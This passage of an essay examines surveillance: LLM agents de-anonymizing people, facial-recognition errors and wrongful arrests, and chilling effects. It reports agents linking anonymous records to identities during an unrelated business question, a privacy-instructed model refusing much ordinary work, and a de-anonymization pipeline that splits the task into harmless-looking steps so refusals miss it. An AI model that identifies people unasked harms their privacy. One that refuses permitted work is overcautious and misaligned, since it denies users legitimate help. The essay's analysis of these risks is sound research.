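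A larger database gives people only limited extra protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would fall to 27% with 100 million, but that is far beyond the range of their data.

People are easier to match across sets of posts when they have written more. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between the main movie forum and several smaller ones, then tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. At 99% precision, meaning 99% of the proposed matches were correct, they matched 2.8% of the users. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the researchers matched 3% of users with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. When they instead used everything people had written on Reddit before and after a one-year gap,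 they matched about a third of them at 99% precision.

The method would probably work less well on people who are trying to hide than it did in these tests. Everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked the account to their real name, so they had little reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a hometown, and those details remained after the names were deleted. The Reddit tests have a different bias, because two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts do. It's hard to see how researchers could avoid this problem entirely, since they can check a match only if they already know who the person is.

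Lermen and colleagues reply that recall may be lower in practice, but the method shouldn't make more wrong guesses about an ordinary account than it did in their tests. Even if they are right, precision would fall. If the system finds half as many people but makes as many mistakes, the share of its answers that are wrong nearly doubles.

### When most people have no match

Most of these tests also guaranteed that every account had a match in the database. An agency that compares anonymous accounts with a list of, say, known activists would have no such guarantee, and most of the accounts would belong to people who aren't on the list. For those accounts the system can't give a right answer, but it can still give a wrong one. Lermen and colleagues express the effect as

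Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. TPR is the recall, FMR is the share of accounts with a match that get a wrong name, and FPIR is the share of accounts without a match that get any name at all. Suppose that these three rates are 45%, 0.45% and 0.5%, and that the agency checks a million accounts:

| Accounts with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
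|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 450,000 | 4,500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,500 | 4,995 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45 | about 5,000 | 0.9% |

The same system goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. The operator can respond by raising the minimum score for accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, they could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

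That estimate goes further than their data can support. To reach 90% precision in such a case, the system would have to wrongly name no more than about one in a million accounts that have no match. The researchers tested only about 5,000 such accounts, so a single error would have ruled out the result. But a system that wrongly names one in 5,000 would often make no errors in a test of that size, and its precision here would be about 4%. The method is much more reliable for an agency that has a short list of suspects and some other reason to think they are on a forum than for one that searches the whole internet.

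### Names nobody asked for

In March 2026, Ko, Jeong and colleagues tested how little information an AI agent needs to identify someone in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 users, giving the agent a few of each person's ratings, with some of the stars and all of the dates slightly altered. With two ratings, GPT-5 identified the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older method. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method, at 53.3%.

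They also returned to the search histories that AOL published in 2006 without users' names. From more than 1.6 million long histories, they chose 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web access named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. Since they picked these histories for their detail, the result doesn't show how many AOL users are identifiable. Identifying someone this way could attach their name to searches about an illness, a debt or a family crisis.

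In both experiments the researchers had asked for an identity. In another, they gave agents two tables of ten people each, one anonymous and one with identities, that had exactly one person in common, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still linked the two records in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. The task was easy because the tables were so small, but the result means that an analyst with an innocent question can end up with someone's identity, so a rule against asking for names would not be enough.

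### What defenses can do

When users asked the agents to find a particular person, an instruction to protect privacy cut GPT-5's success rate in Ko and colleagues' experiments from 85% to 2%, with little effect on its other work. The instruction cut Claude 4.5's success rate from 98% to 3%, but Claude also became so cautious that it completed only 45% of its tasks, down from 99%. Whoever runs the agent writes the instructions, so this defense helps a company that wants to avoid identifying its customers but doesn't stop an investigator who is trying to identify someone.

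AI companies could try to make their models refuse such requests. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because their pipeline splits the task into summarizing, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless. They think websites could reduce the risk by limiting bulk downloads of users' posts.

People can also try to protect themselves by changing what they post, but deleting the obvious details isn't enough. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, ages, organizations and similar details from Reddit comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The model could still use local slang and other hints that the tool had missed.

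Rewriting the revealing phrases works better. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM find and reword the phrases that gave a trait away. On two sets of synthetic posts, this cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from about 68% to between 24% and 42%. They also found that adding a specially chosen string of text to a post could make some open models refuse to answer, which brought accuracy below 5%. But finding the string requires access to a model's internal workings, and an investigator can switch models or delete the string.

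Even a good rewriting tool protects only the posts a person runs through it. She can't use it on the ads she sees or on what her friends write about her.

### Why consent and deletion miss inferences

Privacy rules often rely on asking people for permission when a company collects their data and letting them have it deleted later. Both work reasonably well for a fact that someone typed into a form. But an inference is made later, often by a company or agency the person has never dealt with. Someone who clicked "Like" on curly fries agreed, at most, to share that she liked them. Nobody could have told her what else the click would reveal, because that depended on the clicks of thousands of other people. Kosinski and colleagues warned that anyone can apply a model that makes such inferences to large numbers of people without their consent or their noticing.

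European data protection law covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person," and Staab and colleagues argue that this includes the traits they inferred. Even if it does, a person can ask for a guess to be deleted only if she knows that it exists and who has it. With an LLM, there may not even be a stored guess. An official can ask the model whether she is likely to be pregnant, read the answer without keeping a record of it, and ask again next week if her posts are still available.

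Deleting a person's data from the model's training set would do little to protect that person. If one of Kosinski's 58,466 volunteers had withdrawn, the weights would barely have changed, and the model would have predicted that volunteer's traits just as well as anyone else's. Each person who answers a questionnaire makes it a little easier to guess the answers of people who refused.

People can be exposed by what others share. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes several studies that inferred sensitive traits from people's social links and group memberships. Kosinski and colleagues cite earlier research in which a person's position in a network of Facebook friends predicted sexual orientation. Suppose a woman has never posted anything, but forty of her friends have uploaded their phone contacts to an app. The company can see that her number appears in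 all forty contact lists. If most of those friends belong to one church or one political group, it can guess that she does too. The company needs an identifier to attach that guess to, such as her phone number, which her friends have already supplied.

### Does a machine that reads everything invade anyone's privacy?

A defender can accept all of this and still argue that the innocent lose nothing as long as only a computer draws the conclusions. Posner (2005) argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* that machine sifting invades nobody's privacy because a computer is not a sentient being. In his account, computers search the mass of data for names, phone numbers and other clues, and intelligence officers read only what the search selects. He thought the only valid reason to stop officers from reading the selected material was the fear that they would use it for blackmail or to intimidate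 political enemies, a danger he considered remote.

Posner has a point, since a spam filter processes every email a person receives and hardly anyone feels spied on. Even *Posner forgets himself* (2005), a hostile reply on Kieran Healy's blog, granted that computers aren't sentient. If a machine reads a million letters, passes nothing on and keeps no copy, it is hard to say what the writers have lost. They may still feel watched, but that is a different harm from having someone learn their secrets. *People Can Be So Fake* (2010) reports that people react to machines that seem to observe them even when they know no person will see the results.

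When people objected that Google's computers scanned their Gmail messages to choose ads, a Google executive compared this to worrying about being seen naked by one's dog. In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), Schneier replied that a computer, unlike a dog, can store what it processes and report it to people, who act on it. The FBI can also order Google to hand over its records. He pointed out that under a 1982 Defense Department manual, information counts as "collected" only once an employee has received it for use. By that definition, an agency could store everyone's email and claim to have collected almost none of it.

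Schneier concludes that something is surveillance if a person could look at the data, whether or not anyone does. This seems too broad. Someone at an email company could probably look at what the spam filter processes, but the filter is very different from an intelligence program. A better test is which conclusions reach a person who can act on them.

Posner's computers passed on documents. An officer who searched for a phone number got the messages that contained it and learned about the people whose messages he read, so the number of messages officers opened was a fair measure of how much privacy people lost. An LLM can pass on conclusions instead. An officer could ask it which teachers in a city are probably gay and get a list of names without opening an email. Posner's points about the computer would still be true, since it isn't sentient and has kept the officer from reading anyone's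 mail. But the gay teachers on the list would have lost the same secret as if he had read it all, and any straight teachers on it would have been wrongly identified as gay.

Two systems can process the same emails and affect an innocent person very differently. One might alert an officer when a message appears to describe a planned bombing and delete everything else, so it will probably never produce a sentence about her. Another might answer any question an officer types, so it will produce one whenever an officer asks about her. Posner's argument treats the two systems alike because a machine does all the reading in both.

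The test also has to cover decisions that no official reviews. Schneier mentions credit ratings and airport security, where software's conclusions affect how people are treated. If a computer puts a traveler on a list for extra searches, airport staff search her whether or not anyone has read the reason. They are still acting on the computer's conclusion, because someone decided in advance what would happen to people on the list.

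This test is more favorable to surveillance than Schneier's. Under it, a defender can argue that a program does little harm even if it processes everyone's messages, as long as it produces few conclusions and few people receive them. But to make that case, the defender has to say which questions officials may ask, who may ask them and what happens to the answers.

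## What automated screening catches and whom it wrongly flags

The third assumption behind the nothing-to-hide argument is that real screening systems come close to telling officials only about dangerous people. If officials learned only about those people, the innocent would lose little, even if software read everyone's messages. Some systems do come close, and have caught people whom the police had failed to find for years. Others raise so many false alarms that nearly everyone they flag is innocent. Much of the difference comes from how rare the targets are and whether anyone can check the system's results.

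### What surveillance has caught

According to the London Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the technology has led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and more than 1,400 of those arrested have since been charged or cautioned. About a quarter of the arrests were for violence against women and girls.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, with cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture. Officers made 173 arrests, including those of a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years. They probably would not have found her soon without the cameras.

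The force also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. This is weaker evidence because the force gave no figures for a similar area without the cameras, and officers were on the street during every deployment. The British Transport Police also saw crime fall during its trial at railway stations, although no alert there had led to a confirmed match. Jaffer's *Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout* quotes that force as crediting its wider policing and the extra officers for the drop.

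*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations of ordinary security cameras and found that crime fell by about 13% where cameras went up, relative to comparison areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and the review found no significant effect on violent crime.

For intelligence programs, the best evidence comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal watchdog whose members could read classified files. In January 2014 it reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the Board thought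 the FBI might have found him without the records.

Six months later the Board reached nearly the opposite verdict on Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. It counted about 30 cases in which this collection had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. In 2023 a divided Board again judged the program highly valuable, but said the government had shown much less value in searching the collected data for information about Americans.

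The contrast is probably due in part to targeting. Section 702 collection starts from a particular foreigner's phone number or email address, while the phone-records program collected records of everyone's calls. Targeting can't be the only reason, because Section 702 also captures what people said. The claim that "surveillance stops attacks" has good evidence behind it for Section 702 but almost none for the phone-records program.

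### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agency screens 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists. The base rate, the share of people screened who are terrorists, is 1 in 100,000. The system's recall is 99%, so it flags 2,970 of the terrorists. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is 0.1%, so it also flags about 300,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are terrorists, is 2,970 out of about 303,000, or about 1%.

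The formula for matching accounts to names applies here too, without its term for people matched to the wrong name:

Precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. When the trait is rare, 1 − b is almost exactly 1, so precision depends on how f compares with b·r. Flags are right at least half the time only if f is no larger than about b·r, which here is roughly 1 in 100,000. This system's false-positive rate is a hundred times that. Raising its recall to 100% would barely help.

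In this example, a person the system flags is 99% likely to be innocent, though someone who hears that the system is "99% accurate" may assume she is 99% likely to be guilty.

The system is still useful, because it cuts the search from 300 million people to 303,000 and misses only 30 terrorists. If clearing each person takes ten hours, the work would occupy about 1,700 investigators for a year, and most governments would gladly employ that many to find nearly 3,000 terrorists. Doctors similarly accept many false alarms in cancer screening because the next step is usually another test. Low precision is much more dangerous when the next step is an arrest or a travel ban.

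A second check can also raise precision a great deal. Suppose the agency rechecks everyone it has flagged, using a test with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. How much precision rises depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

| Stage | Terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 2,970 | 300,000 | 1% |
| Both checks, with independent errors | 2,940 | 3,000 | 50% |
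| Both checks, if the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 2,940 | 32,700 | 8% |
| Both checks, if the second repeats half of them | 2,940 | 151,500 | 2% |

In practice, separate checks seldom make independent errors, because the innocent people flagged by the first check are the ones whose records look most like a terrorist's. A journalist who interviews militants calls them, travels to their towns and reads their websites. If a system that examines phone calls flags her, a second system that examines travel or reading probably will too.

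Police lineups have the same weakness when they follow a facial recognition search. Officers often show a witness the suspect's photo among five "filler" photos of other people. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, points out that the suspect is likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, because the software picked him for his resemblance. A witness who chooses him has mostly confirmed that resemblance.

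Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, pursued Robert Dillon after such a search, and two witnesses picked out his photo. Biometric Update reports that the police cited the witnesses to show that they hadn't relied on the software alone. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never visited the city, according to the AI Incident Database.

### Why a short watchlist does better

London's live cameras do much better than the hypothetical terrorist detector. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than 3 million faces and gave ten false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The deployments led to 962 arrests. Even if only the alerts that ended in an arrest count as correct, about 99% were right.

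The cameras have two advantages. Wanted people are fairly common in the crowds the cameras scan. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts arrests in 2025 at three per 10,000 faces, about 30 times the base rate in the terrorist example. The false-positive rate is also far lower, at about 1 in 300,000, because the software only has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. At that rate, the search for 3,000 terrorists would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and three-quarters of its flags would be right.

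A longer list reduces this advantage, because every added face is another chance of a false match. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the force's software at the loosest setting the force uses. The software wrongly matched about 1 in 60,000 people against a list of 1,000 faces and 1 in 6,000 against a list of 10,000.

Even when the error rate is very low, an alert isn't trustworthy if nobody on the watchlist walks past. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the system gave one false alert alongside the 173 arrests. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the £320,000 railway trial scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The two trials had almost the same rate of false alerts, but nearly every alert in Croydon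 was right, while the railway police confirmed no matches.

Police forces usually quote errors as a share of all the faces scanned. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that a trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and gave nine incorrect alerts, which the police called an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. The police figure measures how likely the cameras are to flag a passer-by by mistake, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. The trial led to 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If those were all the correct alerts, about one alert in 32 was wrong, which is still a good result but sounds much less impressive than 0.00065%.

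A correct alert means only that someone is on the list. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that most people London's cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Some were on the list because a court had restricted what they could do, and checking on them may be reasonable. But the software's accuracy doesn't show whether the police were right to list someone.

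Officers can usually correct a mistake on the street quickly by comparing the person with the photo. In London, they didn't stop four of the ten people the system wrongly flagged, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But Shaun Thompson, whom a camera misidentified in February 2024, told the BBC that his stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive."

### Who gets misidentified

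Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on the racial makeup of the crowd. If 40% of the crowd had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten errors would have involved Black people only about 1% of the time. In a crowd that was half Black, the chance would have been about 5%. The watchlist's makeup also matters because software tends to confuse people of the same race. A list with many Black suspects can therefore expose Black passers-by to more false matches, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

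Test results depend heavily on the software and its settings. The Metropolitan Police cite the National Physical Laboratory's finding that their live system is balanced by ethnicity and gender at the settings they use. But the laboratory also tested the software that British police use to search custody photos, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At a loose setting, searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

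*The Guardian* reported that month that police chiefs had tightened the setting to reduce this bias, then reversed the change after forces complained. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The reversal preserved more leads for police, but most of the added risk of error fell on Black and Asian people.

Trade coverage is more optimistic about newer software. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* points to very small differences between groups in the latest benchmarks. But CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, cites research finding a much larger gap in the system that performed best as of March 2025. Among women from West Africa who were older than 65, its false-positive rate was 358 times the rate among men from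 Eastern Europe between 35 and 50. Both claims could be true, because the 358-fold gap compares groups at opposite extremes and a large multiple of a tiny rate may still be small. For example, 358 times one in a million is about 1 in 2,800.

### How a lead becomes an arrest

The known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States mostly come from searches of stored photos. Investigators take a picture from a crime scene and look for similar faces in a large database. The search can return a lookalike even if the culprit isn't in the database.

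Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, list fourteen people, most of them Black, whom American police wrongly arrested after such matches. In at least seven of the cases, a witness picked the person from a lineup tainted by the match. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail over bank frauds committed there.

A bank investigator had sent a picture of the culprit to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. This hid the software's role and made a single lookalike match seem like two pieces of evidence. None of the detectives checked where she had been,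 though social media posts tagged with her location would have shown that she was in Oklahoma.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's answer too much weight and to overlook evidence against it. It would explain much of what Yu and Wessler describe. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they were looking for. Haste or poor detective work could also cause such mistakes, but a plausible computer match makes them easier to make.

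Telling officers that a match is only a lead hasn't solved the problem. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. One of its detectives arrested him for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). British police inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches and that forces did not always record their searches.

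Firmer rules may work better. After three wrongful arrests, Detroit's police stopped letting officers seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a lineup. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that facial recognition searches there have fallen by 91% since 2023. This figure doesn't show how many errors or arrests the police have avoided.

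Nobody knows how common such arrests are. The list of fourteen cases since 2019 is incomplete because it omits Osorio's, so its length doesn't show that such arrests are rare relative to the number of searches. British police alone ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, by CaraComp's account of the inspection. A 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, which the AI Incident Database summarizes, found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after facial recognition matches and seldom disclosed it. An innocent person who pleads guilty to avoid a trial might never learn that software had matched her face.

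### Predictions that nobody can check

Osorio could prove where he had been, but as Solove observed, someone accused of a future act can't offer that kind of proof. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains why the agency can't tell whether the system was right either. If the person never attacks anyone, the system may have been wrong, or something may have prevented the attack, such as the agency's own visit to the suspect. If an unflagged person does attack, the system may have missed a warning sign, or there may have been none.

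These predictions can be partly tested. If a system flags 300,000 people in a country that can't plausibly contain more than 3,000 terrorists, at least 99% of its flags are wrong. The agency can calculate this without resolving any individual case, but it still won't know which flags are wrong. It also can't measure recall properly, because it never learns about all the people who were planning something and gave up.

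Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that banks can learn to spot credit card fraud because it happens constantly, while terrorist attacks are too rare to yield reliable patterns. An LLM needs fewer examples than the software they were writing about because it can draw on other text about terrorism in its training data. But the agency still needs known cases to test whether the model's judgments are accurate.

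Just Security adds that an LLM may answer the same question differently when asked again, and that its confident prose can hide weak evidence. Automation bias makes both problems worse. An analyst is more likely to question a score such as "risk: 0.7" than three fluent paragraphs about a man's travels and grievances, which read like the work of a colleague who has looked into him.

### What a flagged person has to fear

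Innocence may not protect people even where officials can check the facts. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used self-learning software to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the software treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the system gave no reason for a score, so the official had to look for a problem without knowing what it was supposed to be.

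The consequences were ruinous for many parents. The authority could demand back the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and that December the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for using nationality in a discriminatory way.

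The software was only one cause. The wrongful accusations had begun years before it, some investigations started with suspicions about a childcare agency, and the harsh repayment rule didn't come from an algorithm. The software helped choose whose forms officials would read closely. Plenty of honest families make small mistakes on forms, and a family with a high score could lose its savings over a mistake that a low-scoring family might never hear about.

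People who trust that a closer look would clear them are often right, but they can lose a great deal before it does. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, after police in Fargo, North Dakota, made a mistaken facial recognition match. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she spent about six months in jail and is now suing for $10 million. Prosecutors eventually dropped every charge against Kimberlee Williams, but by then she had lost her job. The jail released her onto a Maryland street in December, halfway across the country from home, with no phone and no money.

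## How being watched changes lawful behavior

A screening system wrongly flags only some of the people it watches, but anyone who hears about it may change their behavior. Someone who reads that a mistaken face match put a grandmother in jail might skip a lawful protest where the police are using cameras. The fourth assumption behind the nothing-to-hide argument is that innocent people don't react this way, or not often enough to matter.

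*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a chilling effect comes about. A person learns, perhaps from a news story or her own experience online, that someone is collecting data about her. She feels more closely watched, worries that what she does online could later count against her, and holds back. This can happen even if nobody is watching her. A system that reads everyone's messages and keeps almost none of them could therefore still silence people, because they can't see what it deletes.

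### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform

Lawyers usually explain chilling effects by fear of the law. In the classic version, which Frederick Schauer published in 1978, a speaker can't be sure what a vague law forbids or whether a court would judge her correctly. If the penalty is severe, she gives up some lawful speech to be safe. This explanation works less well for surveillance, because people are often watched doing things that carry no penalty, such as reading an encyclopedia article about dirty bombs.

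In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his book on chilling effects, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney argues instead that people who feel threatened or observed do what they think others would do in their place, because fitting in is safer. Sometimes they keep quiet, but Penney argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) that more often they speak and act more conventionally. He names four things that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty about the rules, threats aimed at the person, and the power of whoever is watching. Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov had earlier concluded from psychological research, in *The Conforming Effect*, that people under surveillance conform to their group's norms even when they don't realize it.

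The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people mainly fear punishment, they should avoid whatever the government might punish, however popular it is. If they mainly conform, people with minority opinions should go quiet while those in the majority speak at least as freely as before. Conformity also makes surveys less reliable, because people who conform without noticing can't report the change.

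Penney's theory is hard to test, however, because he also says that conformity can make speech more extreme in a group whose norm is extreme. Silence, blandness and extremism would all count as evidence for the theory unless researchers establish the group's norm beforehand.

In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) looked for a social norm that affects which views people express. In online experiments in the United States, they asked people for their views on gender and race and whether they would publish them. Progressives were more willing to publish, and people who knew that their answers might appear online expressed less conservative views. Nobody faced a legal penalty, so this is good evidence that an audience alone can change what people say. But the audience was the public, and people may care less about what an intelligence analyst thinks of them.

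A survey of 484 Turkish users of X fits the fear explanation better. According to Festic and colleagues' review of earlier research, users who felt more watched by the government were less willing to speak out, but whether they thought most people agreed with them made no difference. Both explanations are probably right in some settings, and fear probably matters more where the government punishes its critics.

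### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described PRISM, a program under which the NSA obtained data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. Millions of people learned about it within days, so researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after the news broke.

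Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, did this with Wikipedia. He took 48 articles that matched the terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security media-monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack." He then added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted the equation

Views = β₀ + β₁·(months since January 2012) + β₂·(0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + β₃·(months since the disclosures) + error

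Here β₁ is the trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the sudden change when they came out, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterward.

Across all 48 articles, β₂ was a drop of 995,085 monthly views, or more than 30%. Press accounts such as Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* reported a fall of almost 30%. But the article on Hamas distorted the total, because its views jumped from a typical 72,000 a month to 900,000 and 1.2 million during two conflicts in Gaza. Without it, the drop was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views each month to a loss of about 26,000.

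Views of English-language Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, leaving a drop of about 10% to attribute to the disclosures. Penney also compared the 30 articles most likely to worry readers with articles on less sensitive subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%, while views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by only 2%.

The comparison with articles about security agencies is less clear. Views of those articles fell by 19% in one version of the analysis and by 7% in another, which corrected for similarity between neighboring months. Penney points out that neither fall was statistically significant, whereas the fall for the terrorism articles was. But he analyzed each group separately, and finding a significant fall in only one doesn't establish that the two falls differed.

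Timing is another problem. Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, which probably led more people than usual to read articles about terrorism that spring. Some of the later fall in readership may be due to that interest fading.

Penney had 415 people rate how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He takes this as a sign that people would avoid the topics, but 2.62 is below the scale's midpoint of 3. Views could still fall by 10% with an average that low, because only a minority of readers would need to stay away.

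A chilling effect of roughly that size seems likely, but Penney claims in his book that NSA surveillance was chilling tens of millions of people, maybe more. He measured page views rather than people, and the sudden drop, excluding the Hamas article, was about 700,000 views a month.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. They tracked 282 search terms throughout 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's list of the year's top searches, and a group of young people in Massachusetts who suggested embarrassing ones. Nearly 6,000 online workers rated how likely each term was to get someone in trouble with the government or with a friend.

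Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and only in the other countries, not the United States. Festic and colleagues report that the later, published version covered 41 countries and found that searches for both kinds of term fell.

Google provides these figures only as an index from 0 to 100, so nobody can tell from them how many searches disappeared. Some may have moved to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. Its traffic grew after the disclosures but was only 0.4% of Google's at the end of 2013. Switching could explain much of the fall only if people used DuckDuckGo mainly for sensitive searches. In that case, they would still have found what they were looking for.

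The two studies support each other because they use different data, though both depend on the same month and partly on the same government list. Both also measured how people reacted to news about surveillance rather than to the surveillance itself, a limitation Marthews and Tucker state. The leaked slides dated Google's involvement in PRISM to January 2009, but people who didn't know about it had no reason to search differently.

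A defender could therefore blame the chilling effect on Snowden's disclosures, but that defense works only for programs that stay secret, and the public can't weigh the costs and benefits of a program it has never heard of. The defense doesn't apply to police cameras, which operate in the open.

### What happens when researchers remind people

Experiments avoid the problem of coinciding events because researchers randomly choose who is reminded of surveillance and when. Festic and colleagues ran one with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland over six weeks in 2023. Every three days, each participant received a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, for a total of 19 times. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would mention data collection. For example, one version of an article covered a new abortion ban in some US states, and the other covered women deleting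 their period-tracking apps because of it.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online. The reminders lowered the average rating by 0.17 points. These ratings measure stated comfort, and people who feel a little less comfortable may still post the same things.

The other two outcomes are closer to actual behavior. Participants could search for sensitive information and paste in a link, and the reminders reduced the odds that they would do so by 13%. If half of them would normally have searched, about 46.5% would have done so after a reminder. The odds of answering a personal question, such as whether they had had a COVID vaccine, fell by 23%. But refusing to tell researchers about a vaccination may be ordinary caution, and Festic and colleagues acknowledge that such restraint isn't always a loss.

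A feeling of being watched may not have caused these changes. The reminders raised that feeling by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, a quarter of their effect on comfort with sharing opinions. Some of the effect may have come from people finding period-tracking apps more awkward to discuss than an abortion law.

Participants who by chance received more reminders were not reliably less comfortable than the others. They were somewhat less willing to search, but there was no clear difference in sharing opinions or answering personal questions. The effect of each reminder may wear off quickly. The test is also weak, because nearly everyone received a similar number of reminders, usually around 13. For sharing opinions, the estimated difference between always and never being reminded was 0.42 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5, so the data are compatible both with no lasting effect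 and with one several times larger than 0.17.

The experiment probably understates the full effect of surveillance, because it measured only the effect of one more reminder. Even without that reminder, participants rated their sense of being watched at 3.69 out of 5. In follow-up discussions with 33 of them, some said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university.

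In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) measured whether people in Kazakhstan would answer political questions. The government there had once made people install software that could decrypt their internet traffic, and in January 2022 its forces killed hundreds of people after mass protests. Karpa surveyed 5,025 people online in November 2023. Before the questions, one randomly chosen group read that the government might be able to see what they did online, another read that encryption protected their answers, and a third read only standard instructions.

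Everyone was then asked whether it is justified to protest for political change, whether it is justified to help Russia avoid sanctions, and whether Russia's war in Ukraine is justified. They could also choose "prefer not to answer," which about 31% did without a reminder of surveillance. The reminder raised this share by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of the question about protest. It had no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week, so it didn't simply make people less cooperative.

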